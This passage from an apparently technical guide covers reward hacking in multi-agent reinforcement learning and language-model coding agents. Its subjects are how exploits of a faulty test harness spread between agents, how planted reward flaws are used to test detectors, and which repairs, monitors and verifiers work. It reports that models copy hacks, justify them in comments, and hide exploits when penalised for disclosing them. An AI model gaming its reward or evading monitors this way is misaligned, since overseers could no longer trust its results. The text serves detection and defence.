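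A low share doesn't show that an agent is safe. A weak model may fail to copy an exploit because it can't get the exploit to work, and the smallest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, had the same 0.4% as GPT-5.5. The result also depends on when the engineer measures it. In another experiment, agents whose first attempt failed received the harness's error report and could try again for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from Qwen, GPT-5.5 then produced at least one hack on 24.9% of the problems it had initially failed.

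### When a hack grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also analysed chains of agents in which each agent learns from the passing submissions of the one before. Only the first agent has trained on the faulty harness. Their theorem gives a propagation factor that determines whether a small share of hacks grows or shrinks along the chain:

R = kθ₁ / u₀

k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that an agent produces a hack when exactly one of its examples is a hack, and u₀ is the probability that an agent passes when none of its examples is a hack.

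Suppose a small share x of the submissions in circulation are hacks. An agent that draws k submissions as examples sees one hack with a probability of about kx, so about kxθ₁ of its own attempts are hacks. About u₀ of its attempts pass without being hacks. The share of hacks among its passing submissions is therefore about Rx, where R = kθ₁/u₀. A small share of hacks dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

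For example, let k be 5 and θ₁ be 0.1. On problems the agents solve 80% of the time, R is 0.625, and a 4% share of hacks falls to about 2.5% after one step and 1.6% after two. On problems they solve 25% of the time, R is 2, and a small share roughly doubles at each step. The agents are equally likely to copy the exploit in both cases, but on the easier problems they produce enough good solutions to dilute it.

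The researchers' measurements fit this account. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, they estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example included comments justifying the exploit, and hacks multiplied along those chains. Without such comments, R was below 1. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, R was below 1 in every condition and the hacks declined.

They then tested dilution by mixing known good solutions into the pool from which Gemini 3.1 Pro's examples came. The formula predicted that hacks would stop increasing once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. Hacks multiplied when no good solutions were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that dilution matters, because only the supply of good solutions changed. However, it comes from one model with three chains per setting.

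The theorem assumes that agents never invent the exploit themselves and that θ₁ and u₀ stay constant along the chain. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, the justifications became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, so an estimate of R from early submissions could be too low. The theorem also applies only when the share is small, and a large initial share can grow even if R is below 1.

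### What to log for each agent and for the group

A group average can hide a single agent's exploit. Suppose nine coding agents pass both evaluators on 60% of problems, while a tenth always passes the faulty harness and never passes the strict evaluator. The group averages 64% on the faulty harness and 54% on the strict evaluator. The tenth agent's gap is 100 points, but the group's gap is ten, which might look like a minor difference in strictness between the evaluators.

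Individual figures can also hide an exploit that is weak and widespread. If each of 50 agents attempts 100 tasks, a decline in success rate from 80% to 77% is less than one standard error for any single agent but more than three for the group's average, provided the agents' errors are independent. An engineer therefore needs both individual and group records.

For each agent, the log should contain:

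- each component of the training reward, with a count of the events that earned it
- the held-out metric, measured on the same episodes as the reward
- every example, plan or stored note that the agent received from another agent
- complete recordings of some episodes, including those with the highest reward

The event counts would show the problem with the foragers from the earlier example, who pick up 50 items a day and eat none. The record of what each agent received can be used to trace a hack to its source. This record should include plans, because exploits can spread even when agents share no code. When Hu and colleagues had the trained Qwen agent write plans in plain language, every clean model they tested produced some hacks while following those plans.

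For the group, the log should contain:

- the share of exploits among the submissions or behaviours that other agents can copy
- how often each pair of agents interacts, and the reward that follows
- how tasks are divided among the agents

Counting drops and pickups between the same two foragers would reveal the passing exploit. The division of tasks matters because exploits can become more common if exploiting agents are given more of the tasks, even if no agent changes its behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, several models that assigned tasks to coding agents chose the exploiting agent more often than its clean counterpart. The models had access to each agent's record on the faulty harness, which counts exploits as successes.

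### Planting an exploit to test detectors

Detectors are hard to evaluate on ordinary training runs because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. Their system, CHERRL, trains a language model on rewards from a second model, the judge, which scores answers against a list of criteria. Another judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a chosen shortcut, such as praising itself or using particular words. The score without the bonus serves as the held-out metric.

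The researchers tested four shortcuts on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health advice. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the researchers suspect the shortcut was too rare for the model to discover in time.

Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which two signals both cross a threshold: the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. They smooth both signals, try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.1 means a fifth of the answers earned it. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut became common, which may not be when quality began to fall.

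The harm depended on which bias was planted. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score to 36.1. Training with the bonus for particular words raised it to 44.4, a smaller gain than without a planted bias. Comparing that run only with its own starting point would have missed the shortfall.

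Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Within each dataset, it began earlier for shortcuts that had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Such shortcuts spread along with real improvement, so early exploitation looks like progress.

The researchers then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log without seeing the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common. The table compares its estimates with those of a general-purpose coding agent and of a fixed monitor that judges sampled steps one at a time. All three use the same model.

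| Run | Onset (range) | CHERRL detector | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
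| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |

The detector's errors add up to 120 steps over the six runs, compared with 198 for the coding agent. The format run accounts for 82 of the 120, but the detector's estimate for that run still fell within the range of plausible onsets. The fixed monitor missed three runs, and giving it the visible score didn't help. Comparing answers across training shows that self-praise has become the norm, even though a single answer containing it may look harmless.

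This is a good result for finding the onset after a run has ended. The task would be harder for a live monitor, which couldn't compare current answers with later ones. All six runs in the comparison contained an exploit, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a healthy run. Each run also had only one planted bias, and the same small model produced all the answers.

### Evaluator stress tests

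Another approach is to change the agent's output or environment and check whether the reward drops. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) distinguishes reward that depends on exploitable features, such as formatting or a physics bug, from reward that depends on content. For example, an engineer could remove the headings and bold type from an answer while keeping its meaning. If the score drops sharply, much of it came from the formatting. The method also checks that each change preserved the meaning, since otherwise a lower score might be deserved.

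The same idea applies to simulated agents. In hide-and-seek, an engineer could stop agents from pushing themselves along while off the ground. This would remove the advantage of seekers that surf on boxes but would have little effect on seekers that climb ramps.

The current version of the paper (January 2026) reports two sets of results. The first version (July 2025) had a different title. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of exploits that the test detects.

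| Setting | Test cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 15 environments and 5 algorithms | 2,156 episodes labelled by experts | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, 4 tasks and 2 judges | 1,200 outputs labelled by people | 74.2% | 78.6% |

Shihab and colleagues also report that warning signs appeared in the language models before quality declined. The component that tracks the correlation between the reward and the true outcome worked in both settings without modification. The researchers had to design the changes to outputs and environments separately for each setting, so an engineer applying the method to a new game must first guess what kind of feature the agents might exploit.

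### False alarms

A detector's precision depends on how common exploits are, so it can be far lower in use than on a test set with a higher share of exploits. Suppose 2% of training runs contain an exploit, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the runs without one. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 contain an exploit, and the detector catches 18. It also flags 49 of the other 980, so only 18 of the 67 flagged runs, or about 27%, contain an exploit.

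| Share of runs with an exploit | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

The stress test's precision of 78.4% needs the same adjustment. If half of the labelled episodes were exploits, that precision and a recall of 81.7% imply false alarms on about 22.5% of healthy episodes. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 7% of alarms would be correct if 2% of episodes were exploits.

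A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examines the 67 flagged runs and makes errors independent of the first detector's. It will confirm about 16 of the 18 exploits and only two or three of the 49 healthy runs. About 87% of the confirmed alarms are then correct, but the two checks together miss almost a fifth of the exploits. In practice, the gain is likely to be smaller because both detectors may flag the same unusual but legitimate behaviour, such as two foragers carrying food in relay. A strict evaluator is a better second check than another detector of the same kind because it measures the outcome instead of looking for suspicious behaviour.

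Testing a run repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate at each checkpoint and examines a healthy run at 20 checkpoints, it has a 64% chance of raising at least one alarm, assuming independent errors. Requiring alarms at two consecutive checkpoints lowers that chance to under 5%, but the engineer must wait for another checkpoint before acting.

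## Closing exploits without creating new ones

Engineers can close an exploit by changing the reward, the environment or evaluator, the learner, or the way the agents interact. Any of these changes can open another loophole or cause a different kind of failure. For example, the foragers pass one item back and forth in a field where the designers had already closed a simpler loophole.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

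Designers often reward intermediate steps, such as picking up food, because the outcome they want comes too late or too rarely to guide learning. Researchers call this reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

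F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted additional rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The terms for later states cancel the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

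In the foraging field, if Φ is the number of items the team holds and γ is 1, a drop earns −1 and a pickup earns +1. The passing cycle of two drops and two pickups therefore earns 0. If the designers also give 1 point for eating an item, that point cancels the resulting loss of potential. The forager keeps the 1 point it got for picking the item up, so eating 20 items still earns 20 points.

The shaping has to replace the old pickup bonus. If the designers added the shaping to the old reward instead, passing would still earn about 50 points, because this kind of shaping preserves the best policy even when that policy is an exploit.

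Designers also need to set the potential of an episode's final state to zero. Otherwise, foragers that hold five items when the episode ends at dusk would keep 5 points for food they never ate.

The discount factor in the shaping must match the learner's. Suppose the learner uses 0.95 and the shaping uses 1. Picking up an item gives a reward of 1, and dropping it one step later gives a penalty worth 0.95 after discounting, so the agent makes a net gain of 0.05 each time it does both. If the shaping also uses 0.95, the reward for the pickup is 0.95 and the two amounts cancel. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used these mismatched values in most of its experiments and found the practical effect negligible.

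Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may change the best policy unless the task meets further conditions. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to several agents. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by the same amount whatever the agent does, so its best response stays the same and the game keeps its Nash equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some games.

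The agents may still reach a different equilibrium, because shaping changes what they explore. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a state in which the two agents earn 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Over 100 repetitions, agents without shaping reached the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatches lowered it to 0%, and the agents settled on the safe reward, which is also an equilibrium.

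A fourth group instead received ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match only 20, so the agents learned to mismatch. The bonuses created a new equilibrium, while the badly chosen potential could only steer the team towards a worse equilibrium that already existed in the original game.

Potentials can also change during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) builds them from evolving estimates of how much each agent contributes to the team. The terms still cancel if the algorithm later subtracts the same value it added for each potential.

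### Paying each agent for its contribution

Difference rewards address a different flaw, in which an agent receives the team's reward without contributing to it. The difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(without agent i)

where G is the team's reward. Suppose one warehouse robot delivers ten boxes while another stands idle. Under a shared reward, both receive 10. With difference rewards, the first receives 10 − 0 = 10 and the second receives 10 − 10 = 0. If the second robot starts to deliver four boxes of its own, its reward rises to 4.

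An action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on that agent's action (*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, 2017). For the same reason, difference rewards can't correct a flawed team reward. The passing foragers earn about 50 points together, and either one alone would earn at most 1. Each would therefore receive a difference reward of about 49 for an exploit that starves them both.

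Difference rewards can also fail to credit duplicated work. If two fire crews soak the same burning cell, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero even though one crew was needed. The result also depends on whether "without the agent" means that the agent stands still or is absent. An idle robot that blocks an aisle has a difference reward of zero compared with standing still, but a negative one compared with being absent. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that choosing a default action can be problematic, and that calculating the difference reward requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

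With a simulator, each agent needs its own replay at every step. For eight agents in a 100-step episode, this adds 800 simulated steps if each replay covers one step, or about 40,000 if each runs to the end of the episode.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested the one-step version of difference rewards with eight simulated firefighting agents. For each agent, the simulator repeated the step without that agent's water or firebreak but with the same random draws for the fire's spread. The burn score, which measures how long cells burned (lower is better), fell from 26.6% with a shared reward to 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs with matching seeds. They also did better than a simpler scheme that rewards agents for treating cells on or next to the fire, and so rewards two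 agents for the same work.

To reduce computation, Moghaddasi trained critics to estimate each agent's credit without replays, but agents that learned from these estimates did no better than those trained on the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's return well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. The comparison covers a single simulator, but it shows that accurately predicting the team's return doesn't guarantee accurate credit. For teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) limits computation by removing one agent at a time instead of evaluating every subset of the team.

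### Repairing the environment or the evaluator

Engineers can also make the exploit impossible by changing the environment instead of the reward. In the foraging field, they could forbid dropping food, which would end both the passing and the legitimate relay. On a map where both foragers can survive only by relay, the ban would turn reward exploitation into an environment-induced failure. Engineers should therefore run a feasibility witness again after changing an environment.

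Repairs to an evaluator can be too narrow. The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues used for auditing blocks all three known exploits, but if it replaced the faulty test harness, it would still reward programs that contain the expected test answers. Further training would probably make such programs more common unless the test inputs changed with every attempt.

### Keeping the learner close to a trusted policy

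Another repair limits how far the learner can move from a policy that the engineer trusts. The learner maximises its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is

Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π₀(a)]

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the trusted one, and β sets the penalty's strength. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and grows as the learner gives more probability to actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a)e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward.

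Suppose the foragers choose once a day between honest foraging, which earns 20, and passing food, which earns 50. The table shows how often they pass food under the best penalised policy.

| Penalty strength β | Trusted policy passes on 2% of days | Trusted policy passes on 20% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 29% | 83% |
| 5 | 89% | 99% |

A strong penalty works well only if the trusted policy rarely uses the exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change.

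The penalty also limits real improvements. If the trusted policy takes a better foraging route, worth 30 points, on 2% of days and otherwise earns 20 points, a penalty of 30 lets the route's share rise only to 2.8%. The exploit's share rises to 5% because the exploit is worth more points. If the agents in a team choose independently, their divergences add up, so many small departures can amount to a large change in the joint policy.

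*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this drawback in language models. In one setting, training with a weaker penalty had reduced reward hacking. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. Staying close to the trusted policy did harm because that policy was worse than the one training would otherwise have reached.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient. The gradient penalty steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the network's parameters change slightly. They argue that exploits often depend on narrow peaks in the reward, such as a format that makes a judge accept a wrong answer. In one run, a small model learned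 to fool a judge on school maths problems, even though the judge could see the correct answers. The gradient grew as the true reward collapsed, and adding the gradient penalty prevented the collapse.

Ackermann and colleagues report that their method did better than the KL penalty across several kinds of language-model training. But their theory assumes continuous actions. They also don't show that the method avoids exploits that earn a high reward over a broad range of policies. Food passing could be such an exploit, since many slightly different ways of passing earn almost the same reward. They found that resetting the trusted policy during training kept the reward more accurate. Resetting lets the learner keep improving, but a reset after an exploit has begun makes the exploit part of the trusted policy.

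### Review by the coder or by another agent

Changing how agents interact can stop an exploit from reaching the final product even if some agents still attempt it. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of code review in teams where a planner trained on the faulty harness wrote plans for clean coding agents.

In self-review, the coder had to check before each submission whether its program solved the problem or cheated the grader, and rewrite it if it cheated. The instructions didn't describe any particular exploit. Self-review reduced the share of problems with a confirmed hack for every coder tested, but most coders still produced some hacks.

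The other method used a separate verifier to accept or reject each submission. Verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers accepted more hacks when told that the submission had passed all the automated tests, probably because they treated the faulty result as evidence of quality. An engineer can avoid this by withholding the test result from the verifier.

Hu and colleagues also returned the verifier's objections to the team, which could then try again. All 13 models tested as verifiers reduced the number of hacks delivered, several of them to zero or nearly zero. But even these strict verifiers rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed by hand were genuine. The loss can be large. Suppose 70 of 100 submissions are genuine and 30 are hacks. A verifier that accepts 5% of the hacks and rejects 20% of the genuine solutions delivers one or two hacks but discards 14 genuine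 solutions.

Wrongful rejections also affect whether hacks spread. With a verifier, the propagation factor R from the earlier analysis becomes

R × a_H / a_N

where a_H is the share of hacks that the verifier accepts and a_N is the share of other passing submissions that it accepts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was about 3.40. A verifier that accepts 40% of hacks and 90% of other submissions lowers it only to 1.51, so a small share of hacks still grows. To stop the growth, the verifier must accept hacks less than 29% as often as other submissions. Rejecting more of both in equal proportion doesn't help.

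Honest alternatives also matter when one agent combines the work of several. Hu and colleagues gave an aggregator four candidate programs, one of them from an exploiting Qwen agent, and told it which had passed the faulty harness. When only the exploiting agent's program had passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a confirmed hack in 34.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 23.1%. When a clean agent's program had also passed, both rates were 0.5% or less. The problems in these cases were probably easier, so the honest alternative may not explain the whole difference.

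The verifiers in these experiments weren't learning. If the coder trained on a verifier's verdicts, it could learn to write hacks that the verifier accepts. Other changes to how agents interact also have limits. A later section describes pricing programs that colluded less, but still colluded, when researchers altered the timing of the market.

### Checking a repair

The check that takes the least compute is to rescore recorded runs under the new reward before training again. The recordings should include the exploit, ordinary legitimate runs and unusual legitimate runs. The table shows three rescored days in the foraging field. Passing involves 50 pickups and 50 drops, and the relay involves 40 pickups, 20 drops and 20 meals.

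| Recorded day | Survivors | Old reward | Old reward minus 0.5 per drop | Old reward minus 2 per drop | Eating plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest foraging | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Relay | 2 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Passing | 0 | 50 | 25 | −50 | 0 |

The small penalty for dropping food fails because passing food still yields more reward than genuine foraging. The large penalty stops the passing but also makes the relay worthless. Only the last reward function gives the same reward for both successful days and none for the exploit.

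Rescoring can only show that a known exploit no longer pays, because the recordings don't contain exploits that agents have yet to discover.

The next check is to retrain from two checkpoints, one from before the exploit appeared and one from after. The first run shows whether the learner now avoids the exploit, and the second shows whether it can unlearn it. If only the second run fails, the new reward may be sound, but the policy may explore too little to stop using the exploit. The engineer should discard that checkpoint. If both runs earn a high reward while the held-out metric stays low, the learner has probably found another exploit. If reward and metric are both low, the repair may have removed useful guidance or made the task impossible.

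The engineer should also continue training the earlier checkpoint under the old reward for the same number of steps. If the exploit doesn't return there either, its absence under the new reward is weak evidence that the new reward fixed the problem. In three of the six runs in which Wang and colleagues saw a model exploit a planted flaw, a 200-step test would have ended before the exploit became common.

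Finally, a fix must raise the held-out metric as well as reduce the number of exploits, since agents that do nothing don't exploit anything. The metric must also not share the reward's flaw. When Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for self-praise in instruction-following training, the model scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without. The researchers suspect that the exploit happened to suit that judge's preferences. An engineer who relied on Arena-Hard alone might have concluded that removing the bonus made the model worse.

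### Why performance may drop after a repair

A successful repair often lowers the training reward. When two foragers stop passing food and start eating it, their reward falls from 50 points to 20, but both survive, whereas neither did before. Similarly, if a coding agent passes 90% of problems on a faulty harness and 30% on a strict one, the strict harness reveals a weakness the agent already had. An engineer can check for this by scoring the same checkpoint under both versions before any further training. Any drop comes from the change in measurement, because the policy hasn't changed.

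A further drop can follow while the agents relearn. A critic trained on the old reward may still predict 50 points, so a day without the exploit that earns 20 is scored as 30 points below the prediction until the critic's estimates adjust. A DQN replay buffer may also contain old rewards for passing, which the engineer should recalculate or delete. These effects should fade with training, and the held-out metric should then rise above its pre-repair level.

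Some repairs cause a lasting loss of performance. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the first version of the paper on stress tests, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported that their countermeasures reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. If the held-out metric stays below that of a comparable honest policy, the repair may be restricting useful behaviour.

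### Whether patching is worthwhile

One objection to patching is that each repair invites the next exploit. The foragers' exploit, for example, got around an earlier patch. More generally, a theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that a non-trivial patched reward usually remains hackable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective. Patches can also make exploits harder to detect. Hu and colleagues cite two studies in which penalising models for disclosing their exploits led the models to conceal them. Shihab and colleagues found that countermeasures were harder to apply outside controlled tests, partly because agents adapted to them.

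A reward function is hackable if some bad policy earns a higher reward than a better one, even if training never finds it. A patch that leaves some exploits in place is therefore still useful if they are so hard to find, or add so little reward, that training doesn't reach them. Some repairs also remove a whole class of exploits. Potential-based shaping stops agents from gaining anything by repeating a cycle to collect the shaping reward, and running programs separately from the grading code stops them from tampering with it. By contrast, a penalty for dropping food affects only one behaviour, and its designers have to guess how large to make it.

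Narrow patches and penalties that depend on a detector are the most likely to create new exploits, because agents can learn to avoid detection without changing the outcome. Repairs that remove the source of the unearned reward are less likely to do so, but they still need continued monitoring with a measure outside the reward. If engineers turn a strict evaluator into the new training reward, they can no longer use it as a held-out metric and need another one before training resumes.

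## Telling the three failures apart by intervention

All three failures can produce the same training curve. An intervention helps tell them apart by changing one condition, such as the checkpoint, the map or a teammate, and keeping the rest fixed. Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FARL*, built an automated system that works this way with single agents. Before each controlled test, the system records what will change, what will stay the same and the expected improvement. In one task, the agent must find a key, open a door and leave the room. The researchers kept the observations, reward and exploration method the same and changed the learning algorithm and its settings. The success rate rose from 20% to 100%. This showed that the task could be solved and learned with the existing reward, so the earlier failures came from the original algorithm or its settings.

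### An order of tests

The least demanding tests should come first, because the others are hard to interpret without them. An engineer should start by checking the measurement, comparing a few recorded episodes with the logged figures, since a log that omits survivors can make progress look like collapse. The engineer should also plot each seed separately and read the curve at more than one point. One design that Jin and colleagues tested succeeded in 79.9% of episodes after 75,000 steps but only 5.2% after 300,000. Another started at 8.0% and reached 99.5% by 150,000 steps. An engineer who compared them early would have chosen the wrong design. This check can expose a false alarm, but it can't tell the three causes apart.

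The second test is to look for a feasibility witness. Finding one would rule out environment-induced failure. The engineer should also score the witness with the training reward. If it earns more than the agents do, the agents have missed behaviour that the reward favours. If it earns less, the reward favours what the agents are already doing, though this conclusion is provisional because a different witness might earn more than the agents.

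The third test compares the training reward with the held-out metric. If both are low, the engineer needs the witness or an upper bound on B to tell policy collapse from environment-induced failure.

The other three tests change the conditions. The engineer first runs old and new checkpoints in old and new environments, then swaps partners, and finally resumes training with the partners frozen. The first two need only test episodes. In the table, the "new" environment is where the failure occurred.

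| Test | Policy collapse | Environment-induced failure | Reward exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility witness in the new environment | Succeeds | Cannot exist | Succeeds |
| Training reward of the witness | Higher than the agents' reward | No witness to score | No higher than the agents' reward |
| Reward and held-out metric | Both low | Metric low, reward usually low | Reward high, metric low |
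| Old checkpoint in the new environment | Succeeds if the agents lost a good policy | Fails | Succeeds until training resumes |
| New checkpoint in the old environment | Fails with low reward | Usually succeeds if the environment changed | Usually fails with high reward |
| Competent partner in place of a current one | Improves the outcome if that partner was at fault | Outcome stays below the success level | May break an exploit that needs two agents |
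| Training resumed with partners frozen | Recovers if the partners' learning caused the trouble | Outcome stays below the success level | Exploit usually persists |

Few runs will match one column exactly. An exploit that depends on a new simulator bug, for example, will disappear in the old environment.

### Old and new checkpoints in old and new environments

Suppose a team of four warehouse robots used to deliver every order on time in 90% of episodes. The rate has fallen to 30%, below the 80% the designers require. An engineer changed the simulated floor plan in the same week as the drop, but still has a checkpoint and a copy of the simulator from before the change. The engineer runs the old and current checkpoints on both the old and new floor plans, with 400 episodes for each combination. The training reward rises and falls with the success rate across the four combinations.

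| | Old floor plan | New floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 90% | 60% |
| New checkpoint | 70% | 30% |

Both the policy and the floor plan contributed to the fall from 90% to 30%. The new plan lowers the old checkpoint's score by 30 points, and the later training lowers the score on the old plan by 20 points. Together they lower the score by 60 points, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate effects. If the policy alone had caused the fall, the old checkpoint would score 90% on both plans and the new one 30% on both. If the floor plan alone had caused it, both checkpoints would score 90% on the old plan and 30% on the new one.

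The fall therefore can't be divided uniquely between the two causes, because the floor plan accounts for 30 points with the old checkpoint and 40 with the new one. This 10-point difference has a standard error of about 4.3, so it is probably real. With 100 episodes in each cell, the standard error would be 8.7, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the difference was real.

These results don't show that the failure is environment-induced. The old robots never trained on the new plan, so 60% is a lower limit on the best a team can do there. If a scripted team reaches 84%, the target is attainable and the failure is policy collapse, even though the change of plan triggered part of it. If a calculation shows that no team can exceed 75%, the failure is environment-induced, but the robots' own behaviour would still explain the gap between 75% and 30%.

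The old checkpoint on the old plan also serves as a control. If it scored 70% instead of its original 90%, the engineer would have failed to restore something, such as the time limit, the format of the observations or the averages the network uses to scale its inputs. The other three results would then be unreliable.

### Swapping and freezing partners

A similar comparison can locate a fault within a team. Suppose two robots succeed together in 90% of episodes before a decline and 30% after it. If the new version of the first robot succeeds 85% of the time with the old version of the second, but the old version of the first succeeds only 35% of the time with the new version of the second, most of the trouble lies in the second robot.

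A swap can also give a poor result when both policies are good but follow different conventions. If both old robots pass on the left and both new ones pass on the right, each matched pair may succeed 90% of the time while the mixed pairs collide. An engineer should test all four pairings to catch this. Ten agents with two checkpoints each make 1,024 possible teams, so in practice engineers swap one agent at a time and can miss faults that appear only when two are swapped together.

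The food-passing foragers have such a fault, because neither can carry out the exploit alone. Replacing one with a script that eats whatever it picks up would break the cycle. Anderson makes the same point about safety in general in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*: a group may lack properties that all its members share, or may have dangerous capabilities that no single member has.

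Freezing the partners, so that they keep acting but stop learning, removes non-stationarity for the remaining learner. If the learner's performance then recovers, the partners' learning was probably part of the problem. More training alone might have had the same effect, so the engineer should also resume a copy of the run for the same number of steps with every agent still learning.

The result of a frozen-partner test depends on which policy the partner is frozen on. In the climbing game described earlier, the agents settled on a joint action worth 7 although another was worth 11. If agent B is frozen on its current action, b1, agent A does best by staying with a1 and earning 7, so the test would wrongly suggest that no better result exists. If B is frozen on b0 instead, A can learn a0 and earn 11. An engineer should therefore include a frozen partner taken from a feasibility witness.

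Freezing the partners' policies can also reveal a social dilemma. If the partners are frozen on a policy of restraint and an agent learns to earn more by taking more than its share, the algorithm is working and the agent's own reward favours the behaviour. The result could change if the partners respond to the agent, because they might punish it for taking too much.

### A pricing market where divergence looked like collusion

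*Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* (Murthy and Pandey, 2026) shows why the measurement check comes first. In the study, two simulated firms sell competing products. Each firm chooses a price between 0 and 2, earns its own profit as reward, and learns with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions such as prices.

If each firm chooses the best price for itself in a single round, both charge about 0.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 0.925. The researchers measure collusion by where the average price p falls between these two:

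Δ = (p − 0.473) / (0.925 − 0.473)

An index of 0 means competitive pricing, and 1 means monopoly pricing. In the baseline, both firms updated their prices at the same time. The index averaged 0.69 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

Whether this result counts as a failure depends on the objective. The firms' owners would call it a success, but for a market designer who wants competitive prices, it is reward exploitation. The baseline firms earned an average of 18.87 per episode, compared with the roughly 13.4 that the study's demand formula gives for a firm at the competitive price, and buyers were worse off.

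In another condition, each firm updated its price at random moments, five times per unit of time on average, and saw its rival's price one time unit late. Three of the five seeds had an index of about 0.35, while the other two had diverged to more than 1.9. The mean was 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.95, so the mean alone would give the false impression that the firms had colluded almost perfectly.

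For the mean to be 1.03, the two diverged seeds must have averaged about 2.05, which corresponds to a price of 1.40, about 50% above the monopoly price. If both firms charged that price, they would lose so many customers that each would earn about 12.1 per episode, compared with 13.4 under competition and 20.2 at the monopoly price. An index based on profit instead of price would be about −0.2. These firms failed by either objective, and lower prices would have earned them more reward, so the failure is policy collapse.

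Murthy and Pandey recognised the divergence and left this condition out of their comparisons. They attribute it to frequent critic updates before the replay buffer held enough varied experience, which is plausible but untested. The firms remained stable at the same update rate with the other three delays, in a grid with three seeds per condition, so a high update rate alone doesn't always cause divergence. Two failures in five seeds are also compatible with a true failure rate from about 5% to 85%.

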